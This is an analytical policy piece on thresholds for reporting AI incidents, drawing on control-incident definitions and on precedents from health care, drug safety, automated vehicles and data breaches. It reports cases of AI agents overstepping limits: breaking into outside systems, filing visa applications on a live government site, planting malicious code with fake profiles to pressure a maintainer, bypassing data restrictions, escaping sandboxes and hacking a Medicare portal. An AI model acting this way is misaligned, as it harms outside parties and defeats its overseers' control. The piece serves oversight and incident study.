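A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that hacks a company causes both, but the agencies also list control incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent that moves machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes payments that nobody approved. A company that reports only cybersecurity incidents could overlook these.

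#### Actions that an adversary directs

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or responds to a secret trigger that someone trained into the model, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) supports this distinction because an attack and an agent crossing a boundary by itself are very different events, even when the headlines look alike.

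Separating prompt injections from breaches an agent starts on its own helps whoever has to fix the problem, because filtering hostile text doesn't stop an agent that goes looking for passwords unprompted. The distinction works less well as a test for reporting, since the engineer must establish the cause before she knows whether the event counts. The cause might also be mixed, as when an agent follows a hostile hint and then goes much further than the attacker asked. And a company could avoid reporting an embarrassing event by calling it a prompt injection. It would be safer to collect all breaches and sort them by cause later.

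Tests of hacking skill raise a different difficulty. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The operator had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the open internet. It is unclear whether the hacking was uninstructed, because Claude was supposed to hack something, but not those systems. The agencies say a control incident could involve exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error", so they would probably count these cases.

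#### Control near misses

The agencies define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The threshold is lower than for an ordinary near miss because the event narrowly avoided is a loss of control, not an injury. The nurse's discovery was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but by the agencies' definitions the hospital's agent had already caused a full control incident. It would have been a control near miss if the agent had tried the administrator's password and found that it had expired.

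#### Training, evaluation and the word "significant"

The definition covers uninstructed actions during development, evaluation and use, so it avoids the EU's dispute over whether research is exempt. The NSA (2026) press release also covers every stage, but it describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts". Under that wording, an agent that broke out of its sandbox and moved around its developer's network might not count. The full text does count such an incident, and companies should follow the full text.

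Neither version defines a "significant" action. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work and, for now, advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring. One developer may therefore record 400 control incidents in a year and another three, even if their agents behave the same way. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses, so the number of incidents a company records will depend heavily on the threshold it sets.

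NIST may eventually help with this. It held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's general incident response guidelines among future work.

### Internal use, open models and small developers

The federal practices are voluntary, but in its September policy brief, GovAI recommends requiring much of the same coverage by law. Mandatory reporting would include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

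Of the two changes in scope, the rule on near misses would help California more, since SB 53 already covers internal incidents. An explicit rule on training and internal use would matter more in the EU, where it would settle the dispute over unreleased models.

Internal use matters because developers use their newest models internally for weeks before there are any customers to complain about problems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

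GovAI's brief concerns frontier AI developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think that focus is too narrow. They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies the models it covers by the money and computing power spent on training. That test does not account for what an agent built on a smaller model can do. The paper cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it went. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works.

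If the hospital's vendor had built its agent on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the model's developer would have no logs and nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, to the companies that build and run agents. But in a case Gomez and colleagues describe, nobody has identified the operator of a coding agent, or the model behind it, after it researched and publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. GovAI's call for more reliable "agent attribution", ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it, addresses such cases.

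The main argument against wider coverage is cost. A company of five people can't search its agents' transcripts the way a frontier developer can, and a demanding rule might lead it to stop keeping them. A lighter duty could require anyone who lets an agent act on other people's systems to file a short form, and only when the agent shows one of the listed behaviours. That duty would have covered the hospital's vendor, which no frontier law does.

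### A test of escalation rules on ten incidents

Most arguments about thresholds are untested, but Gomez and colleagues applied a set of rules to real incidents. The rules are for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. That is a higher bar than monitoring, but rules for monitoring can have the same faults.

They started with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria arranged as a flowchart:

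1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy out its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, without waiting for harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
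6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The flowchart sorts each incident into "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". For each case, the researchers asked at which step the rules would have triggered a response, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

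The result was "escalate" for five of the ten cases: the Grok images, psychological harm to chatbot users, two Russian influence operations, and a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code. The coding agent that attacked the maintainer and an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents, each produced an alert. Security researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from the Moltbook database in under three minutes.

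The rules excluded three cases. The first was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and the second was Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets. The third was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations beforehand, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The flowchart excluded this case because AI had not caused the shooting. That may be right for an international response, but a monitoring scheme should collect reports of warnings that a company saw and did not pass on.

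#### The faults they found

The rules worked well for sudden, severe events but poorly for slow or scattered ones. Gomez and colleagues attribute this weakness to four faults, which they also find in the EU and Californian laws.

- The laws mostly wait for confirmed harm, even where the dangerous event comes first and leaves little time to act.
- They assess each event separately. The EU's financial rules, by contrast, make banks add up computer failures with the same root cause.
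- Some legal tests are impossible to check against a developer's data. An engineer cannot look up whether an event infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The EU's financial rules use numbers instead, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.
- The laws expect an incident to have a beginning and an end. Psychological harm spread over hundreds of thousands of chatbot users has neither, so a rule on cross-border harm would either apply to it permanently or never.

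For that last kind of harm, they propose treating it as banks treat fraud, by accepting that some level is normal, measuring it continuously, and reporting abnormal changes. Developers first need common categories. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for psychosis or mania, while Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential" and found a severe form in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, so their figures can't be added together or compared.

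The study is better at exposing faults than at showing that its own rules work. The same team wrote the rules, chose the ten cases and judged the results, with no independent answer to check them against. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm passed the severity step after they grouped the small events together. But they also say that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that their design has no way of adding categories up. These findings seem inconsistent unless the assessors used their own judgement to get the result they thought right.

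#### What developers see first

Gomez and colleagues' most useful idea for anyone writing a monitoring threshold is what they call detection asymmetry. For most kinds of AI incident, almost all the early signs are inside the developer's systems, and the developer has the least reason to report them. It can see a model help with a weapon, or see the model's weights being copied out of its systems, but not what happens next. A hospital or a police force may see the harm without knowing where it came from. Gomez and Machado's summary of the research, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggests mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding what should trigger a report.

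No outsider could have run Anthropic's searches for break-ins. The company found three of its four break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. Even the company took more than half a year to find the fourth, which dated from January and was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found nothing else as severe.

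A rule for developers should therefore depend on what they can observe and require them to look. Otherwise a company can stay below any threshold by not searching its transcripts. Searching is also complicated. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests.

The asymmetry has exceptions, so a scheme should also accept reports from outsiders. Nothing in any developer's data would have identified the Russian operations, and it took intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors to connect them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI knew they were OpenAI's.

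### A three-level ladder

One way to combine these triggers is a ladder on which each level asks more of the company.

- **Level 1, log internally.** An agent tries to exceed its limits and a control stops it as designed, or it strays from its task but uses only what is open to anyone. The company records the event and its cause.
- **Level 2, report for monitoring.** An agent gets past a control, deceives a person, or acts on a live outside system without permission. The same applies if only luck or the last remaining safeguard stopped it, if a safeguard against severe harm was off, or if 20 level 1 events with one cause occur within 30 days.
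- **Level 3, report by law.** The event meets a statutory threshold. If the company is unsure, it files at level 2 while its lawyers decide.

Level 2 is unusual in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of frontier developers, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and depends on what both sides agree is useful. Level 2 has a fixed trigger, as formal reporting does, but like voluntary sharing it carries no penalty.

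The visa applications of 2026 are a good test of it. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, Hoefer writes, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. A State Department official quoted in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) said that the applications were for non-immigrant visas, that the department processed none of them, and that nobody's systems were compromised. The applications were also incomplete. Anthropic found them by reviewing transcripts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and told the department on 8 October.

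The next day the White House said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The White House called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose.

No statute covered the visa applications, because nobody suffered harm and the model, if it deceived anyone, deceived the State Department and not its developer. But it plainly acted on a live outside system without permission. Anthropic could have argued that the model was only doing its task of submitting a form, but the federal definition covers implicit limits like the one it crossed.

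Three other cases from 2026 fall on either side of the boundary between levels 1 and 2. *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026) reports that Claude reached voter data through the state's public data hub but never entered the registration system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that the company thinks is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. A letter to Anthropic from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar describes an agent that reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a cybersecurity test and created fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer.

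| Event | What decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reaches public voter data in Georgia | The data was open to anyone | 1 |
| Anthropic runs 133 million contractor chats without bioweapon filters | A safeguard against severe harm was off | 2 |
| A model files 20 visa applications on a live government site | It acted on an outside system without permission | 2 |
| An agent tries to plant malicious code, using fake profiles | It acted on an outside system and deceived a person | 2 |
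| Grok produces about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour | Probably a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 3 in the EU, if Article 55 covers the model; otherwise 2 |

The Georgia case would move up a level if Claude had bypassed a barrier to reach the data. In other cases, described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

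The contractor chats count as a hazard because no agent misbehaved and no incident followed. The federal definition would leave them out, so level 2 needs its own clause on safeguards. They are worth including because the discovery changed Anthropic's view of its own products. In a February risk report, published while the filters were still off, the company rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since corrected that rating to low, and says it now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about.

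The Hugging Face breach would have been at level 2 from the moment OpenAI discovered it, whatever lawyers eventually decide about level 3.

### Whether "could have caused harm" has a limit

Taken literally, "could have caused harm" covers almost anything. An engineer who read it that way would report every wrong answer a chatbot gives, since somebody might have acted on it. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026, and each probably followed several failed attempts. An agency that received reports of all of these would struggle to find the few that matter.

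The objection is right about the phrase "plausible harm", and it is a good reason not to make that the only trigger. It applies less to a breached control, because whether an agent got past a permission block is a question about the past that can usually be answered from the log.

Near misses need some judgement about what might have happened, but a scheme can limit how much. Under the ladder, the engineer identifies what stopped the event and doesn't have to work out everything that could have followed. If a control worked as designed, the company logs the event. If the event was stopped only by the last safeguard or by luck, such as a nurse happening to ask about allergies, the company reports it. A company can still exaggerate how many safeguards remained, but it has to name them, and an investigator can check whether they existed.

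Minor events also don't need individual reports. Companies can report twenty blocked attempts with one cause as a single entry, and the receiving body learns more from that than from 20 forms. Anthropic's large search suggests that companies can do this sorting, since it narrowed 9.2 million flagged transcripts to four serious incidents. But what gets reported depends largely on where they set the cut-off. The search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", and a month later the company disclosed the visa applications among a set of behaviours it considers much less severe. A cut-off at the level of a break-in would have excluded the visa applications.

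Words like "significant" and "foreseeable" will remain somewhat vague. This is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, because a company that guesses wrong loses only an hour of somebody's time. It is a bigger problem for GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reporting mandatory, because companies facing a penalty will either report everything or argue over the wording. A legislature that wants to follow GovAI would do better to start with a short list of behaviours and leave the open-ended category to voluntary reporting until there are enough reports to show what it contains.

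## What thresholds have done in other industries

Hospitals, drug regulators, road safety agencies and data protection authorities have collected incident reports for years, and some have changed their thresholds. Their records give an idea of how many reports an AI scheme might receive and how many would be worth reading.

### Hospitals and doctors

If staff had reported only major harm in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, more than 99% of the reports would have been lost. But that figure covers only the incidents that staff chose to report. People may be more willing to admit a harmless mistake than one that injured a patient, so the true share of major harm may be higher.

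Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Measuring how many incidents a scheme misses requires a second, fuller count. Drug researchers can get one by searching patients' records for side effects and checking which ones doctors reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, included studies of any method that measured this gap in hospitals or general practice. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, it covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The studies differed a lot, so 94% is a rough midpoint, not a rate to apply to other fields.

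Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. The British government's *Yellow Card*, an article named after the national reporting scheme, estimates that they report 10% of serious reactions and 2 to 4% of the rest. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that is hard to overlook. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of 4% of the country's 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

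These differences probably have more to do with the doctors than with the threshold. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found under-reporting strongly related to what health professionals knew and thought about reporting. Limiting a scheme to serious events therefore doesn't ensure that people will report them.

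### When Europe lowered its threshold for drug side effects

Until November 2017, drug companies and national authorities had to report only serious suspected side effects to EudraVigilance, the EU's database. Since then they have had to report non-serious ones too. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, received 37% more reports in 2018 than in 2017. EMA's *New EudraVigilance system improves reporting of side effects* attributes most of the increase to the new duty.

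The duty covered only cases from Europe, so the rest of the world can serve as a rough control group. EMA counted 2,015,881 reports in 2018. Reports from the European Economic Area rose 89% to 1,028,386, while, by subtraction, reports from elsewhere grew by only about 6%. The comparison isn't perfect, because some European countries also ran campaigns encouraging patients to report, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without the change of threshold. In the first year, the database received 647,192 non-serious reports and 1,578,723 serious ones, according to EMA's *What's new in Pharmacovigilance?* (2018).

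EMA screens its database for drugs reported with a particular side effect more often than chance would suggest. Adding the non-serious reports made this screening slightly more sensitive without changing the share of its signals that matched known side effects.

People still have to check what the software finds, and they confirm little of it. Applied Clinical Trials reports that over one review period EMA evaluated nearly 9,000 potential signals and national authorities evaluated a similar number. Together they confirmed about 400, or 2%.

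### US crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI is the Standing General Order issued by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since June 2021, the order has required named companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving (as in a robotaxi), and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. NHTSA has amended the order three times.

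| Version | Automated driving: which crashes count | Driver assistance: which crashes count |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Any with an injury or property damage | Those with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a tow-away, or involving a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist |
| August 2021 | No change | No change |
| April 2023 | No change, but a longer deadline for some crashes and a definition of "engaged" | The same |
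| June 2025 | Those with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a struck vulnerable road user; otherwise, damage above $1,000, or any damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Tow-aways no longer count, and a vulnerable road user must have been struck |

The 2021 amendment only moved companies to a new web form. The 2023 amendment gave them five days instead of one to report a tow-away or airbag deployment in which nobody went to hospital and no vulnerable road user was involved (Ballard Spahr, 2023). Only NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the threshold itself.

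#### The effect on counts

Crash counts for automated driving systems rose steeply while the reporting threshold stayed the same. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, found 1,493 distinct crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. For light vehicles, there were 148 in 2022, 295 in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. Robotaxi companies were putting more cars on the road, and more driving leads to more crashes.

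Reports of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) kept rising after the reporting threshold went up. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied stricter criteria and counted 828 incidents up to the end of 2024 and another 1,622 between January 2025 and August 2026. Most of the second group must have been reported under the new rules. If the $1,000 threshold had removed a large share of trivial crashes, the later incidents should look more severe, but the share involving at least a minor injury or an airbag deployment rose only from 12.4% to 13.3%. Either the new threshold filtered out few reports, or crashes became milder at the same time.

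Even per mile, incident counts are hard to compare when the reporting threshold changes. Mengesha and colleagues put automated-vehicle incidents at 9.4 per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, which is 5 or 6 per million miles. The cars may well have become safer, but companies stopped having to report some minor crashes halfway through 2025, so part of the fall may be due to the rule change.

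Driver assistance shows the same pattern. The first data release, in 2022, covered 392 crashes from 12 companies, according to the National Law Review. NHTSA now expects 3,704 reports a year from 43 companies, even though a crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. Designers of a reporting scheme should plan for industry growth as well as the threshold, since growth can easily have the larger effect on the number of reports.

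#### What NHTSA thought the reports were worth

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency narrowed the order because its staff, after reviewing thousands of reports, thought "fender bender" crashes with minor damage were less likely to lead to action. The new exceptions filter out many crashes in which another driver bumps into a stationary automated car. Such crashes are common. Wiacek found that the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of crashes with its system engaged.

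Duplicates were another problem, because the maker of a car and the company operating it could both have to report the same crash. Of the 3,773 filings Jang began with, 437 had been replaced by a later version of the same report and 363 described a crash that another filing already covered. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* say that duplicates from several companies "provided little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion. Since 2025, one report per crash has been enough unless a second company has different information.

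NHTSA also turned down requests to require reports of near misses, saying they would increase the burden on companies. The judgement of an experienced regulator deserves weight, but NHTSA was looking for defects in vehicles that already crash often enough to study, so it had less to gain from near misses than a regulator whose industry has not yet had a catastrophe.

The burden on companies is modest. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours to prepare and that the whole scheme will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. At its estimate of labour costs, the new total is about $2.4 million a year across the industry. This excludes the time NHTSA's own staff spend reading the reports.

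A low threshold can also reveal things that news coverage misses. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, and Abraham and colleagues could see the suspension in California's mandatory collision reports, which fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The suspension was not visible in the AI Incident Database.

#### Tow-aways and the meaning of "notice"

A tow-away is an easy trigger to verify but a poor sign of how severe an automated vehicle's crash was. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was. Robotaxi companies send a tow truck whenever a car cannot resume driving itself, even if it has barely a scratch. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated car is usually the one that was standing still. Counting tow-aways as a sign of severity raises the share of incidents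 that qualify as severe from 13.0% to 42.9%. An AI scheme could make the same mistake by treating every emergency shutdown of an agent as serious. The most cautious companies, which shut agents down at the first sign of trouble, would then appear to have the worst record.

Another weakness of the order is that a company must report a crash only after it has received "notice" of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include unverified allegations and press reports, but a company that collects little data still receives less notice. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry (data sent automatically from its cars) may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

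Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an example from a federal investigation of Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected driving data to evaluate the system but had not set it up to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify crashes if they are technically able to monitor their cars.

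### Vague terms in defect inquiries

Earlier NHTSA inquiries show how companies can respond to unclear requests. The agency had asked car manufacturers for documents about safety defects without specifying which documents it meant. According to Wei and Heim, who draw on a 2005 study, manufacturers denied that there were any defects, sent misleading and confusing answers, or denied that a problem was related to safety. One later issued a voluntary recall for the problems NHTSA had identified.

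The cases come from investigations that someone thought worth writing about, so we can't infer from them how common this was. They do show that the threshold left room for it, because the manufacturer was the first to decide whether a problem was a "safety-related defect." California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" threshold lets an AI developer make much the same judgment first.

Precise wording can also leave a gap. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, reasoning that thieves can't read it. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key, so some states closed the loophole.

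NHTSA's crash order defines a "crash" as any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The agency says it wanted a definition "both broad and objective" that would spare companies subjective judgements. Companies do not have to decide whether the software was at fault before filing.

### Data breaches in Britain and the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applied in Britain too. It requires an organisation to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The organisation has to judge the risk within that time, and it can be fined for failing to report a breach but not for reporting too many.

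The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year of the GDPR, up from about 3,300 the year before. In September 2018 its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that roughly a third of the 500 weekly calls to its breach line came from organisations that decided, after talking to ICO staff, that their breach did not meet the threshold. Some organisations were reporting everything to be safe.

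The office closed more than 12,000 cases in that first year. About 17.5% required the organisation to do something, and fewer than 0.5% ended in a fine or an improvement plan. The other 82% still had some value, since an organisation may have fixed the problem before it reported, and the regulator learns which kinds of breach are common. But the office had to read many reports for a small number of interventions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold, so that organisations would notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a *high* risk.

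The British count also rose because the duty was new for most organisations, and breaches that had always happened now had to be reported. Over-reporting explains some of the increase, and the calls suggest it was a substantial part, but nobody can say exactly how much.

### Three hundred near misses for every accident

Advocates of near-miss reporting often say that near misses far outnumber accidents. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate of up to 300 near misses for every accident. If that ratio held for AI, a scheme that received ten reports of harm could also receive up to 3,000 reports of near misses.

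The number 300 probably comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he wrote that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If his figures are right, there were ten harmless accidents for each harmful one, counting minor injuries as harm. The hospital study found between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one, but more than 80 for each that did major harm. The ratio depends mostly on what counts as harm and how small a slip counts as a near miss.

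Heinrich's evidence is also impossible to check. The safety engineer Fred Manuele could not find the original records, and he noticed that the description of the sample changed between editions of the book.

Preventing near misses may also prevent disasters when both have the same cause. For example, a hospital that stops staff from confusing two similar drug labels will prevent both harmless and deadly mix-ups. Wei and Heim cite research from 1999 suggesting that fewer near misses can mean fewer harm events.

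Counts of minor incidents are a poor guide to the risk of major ones when the two have different causes. Workplace injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery were improving before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Those rates covered accidents such as slips and falls and did not measure hazards such as the pressure in a distillation tower. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken them for evidence that its dangerous processes were under control.

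The number of reported near misses is also a poor target, because a company can lower it by making its product safer or by discouraging staff from reporting, and discouraging reports is cheaper. It makes more sense to judge near-miss reports by the causes they reveal than by whether their number has fallen since last year.

### An illustrative calculation of the workload

This example uses invented numbers to show how a threshold affects the people who read the reports. Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year. Ten do grave harm and 990 do little or none. Companies report eight of the ten grave events and a third of the others. A report of a grave event takes two hours to review, and a report of a minor one takes 20 minutes. Half of the reports of grave events and 3% of the reports of minor ones contain information the agency can act on.

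| | High threshold (grave events only) | Low threshold (all events) |
|---|---|---|
| Events that qualify | 10 | 1,000 |
| Reports received | 8 | 338 |
| Review time | 16 hours | 126 hours |
| Useful reports | 4 | 14 |
| Review time per useful report | 4 hours | 9 hours |

The low threshold takes about eight times as much work and yields three and a half times as many useful reports. That seems worthwhile for an agency with time to spare, but it depends heavily on 3% of minor reports being useful. If only 0.3% were, the agency would work 110 extra hours to find one useful report.

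The low threshold becomes a problem as the industry grows. Under it, a reviewer who can spend 1,500 hours a year on reports can keep up with about 12,000 events. At 24,000 events, the reports take 3,024 hours to review, and she gets through half of them. If she reads them in order of arrival, she finds about 168 useful reports, more than the 96 she would have found under the high threshold. But she leaves 96 of the 192 grave reports unread at the end of the year. Under the high threshold, she would have read all 192 in 384 hours.

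She can avoid this by sorting the reports by severity first, if the form states how severe the harm was. She can then read all 192 grave reports and spend the remaining 1,116 hours on a random sample of about 42% of the minor ones, which brings the total to about 196 useful reports. If she only wants to know how common each kind of event is, she can estimate each kind's share to within about five percentage points from a random sample of 400 reports.

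With sampling, a report describing something entirely new is more likely to be skipped than read. Companies could instead file aggregate returns, with a single entry for all minor events that share a cause. If this reduced the 7,920 minor reports to 400 entries, one person could read them all in about 133 hours. But the companies would then decide which events belong together, and they could put a new kind of failure in an old category. An agency could guard against this by occasionally picking an entry at random and asking for all the events behind it.

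Real reporting workloads can be manageable. NHTSA expects 9,574 filings a year, including updates. At 20 minutes each, two full-time reviewers could read nearly all of them. The forecast may be too high, since it includes 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving systems alone, while Jang found only 3,773 such filings in the order's first five years.

### What transfers to AI

Counts of incidents will be as misleading for AI as they are for cars. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how willing people are to report, how much they use a system and how often it does harm. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about the crash order: a regulator can use the data to spot a problem, but not to tell which company's cars are safer. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage along with the reports because of the extra burden. For an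 AI developer, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of tasks its agents carried out or the hours they ran. The developer already bills customers for much of this use, so reporting a quarterly total should take little extra work.

The method behind the 94% figure would also work for AI. Outsiders could search a random sample of a developer's transcripts for reportable events and check how many the developer had reported. Without such a check, neither a regulator nor the public can tell whether a company that files three reports a year has few incidents or fails to report many of them.

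An AI regulator would need these audits more than NHTSA does. A crash on a public road leaves a damaged car, another driver, an insurance claim and often a police report. NHTSA checks companies' filings against police reports, press coverage and complaints. When an AI agent escapes a test environment without doing damage, the developer's logs may be the only evidence.

The severity figures from hospitals are much less useful for AI. Two nurses who make the same mistake usually make it separately, but thousands of copies of a model can repeat one error within an hour. That might count as one incident or thousands, depending on how the reporting form defines an incident, and any ratio of near misses to harm would change with the count. Some serious harms may also occur without many minor incidents beforehand. For example, a model could help someone build a weapon without first having 300 harmless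 failures.

NHTSA's way of revising its threshold is worth copying. The agency can amend the order itself, and the current version expires after three years, so it has to be reviewed. NHTSA is also wary of needless changes, and kept the 30-second window partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare. An AI scheme could reduce that problem by having companies apply both the old and new thresholds for a few months. If NHTSA had done this in 2025, it could have worked out how much of that year's fall in crashes per mile came from the $1,000 rule.

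## Choosing the reporting channel

A company that decides to report an incident still has to get the report to someone who will act on it. In September 2026 OpenAI emailed an Australian agency to say that one of its models had got into a government website, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. In November a minister tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. These messages show how much of the delay came from the channel and how much from the company.

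### The Medicare portal breach

The breach happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. In *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, Gibson (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figure and took actions OpenAI had not authorised. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the server of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

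Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from the tabled documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during the review of old training runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email, about a "security vulnerability", described what the model had read and written on the server, reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

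Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email on Friday, in a daily sweep of the inbox. The team began checking the reported vulnerability after the weekend. With help from penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, it confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, five days after the email. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not find out until nine days after the email.

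Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered a briefing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

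### The company's delay and the inbox's delay

It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the Prime Minister's office.

| Stage | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI, by writing sooner |
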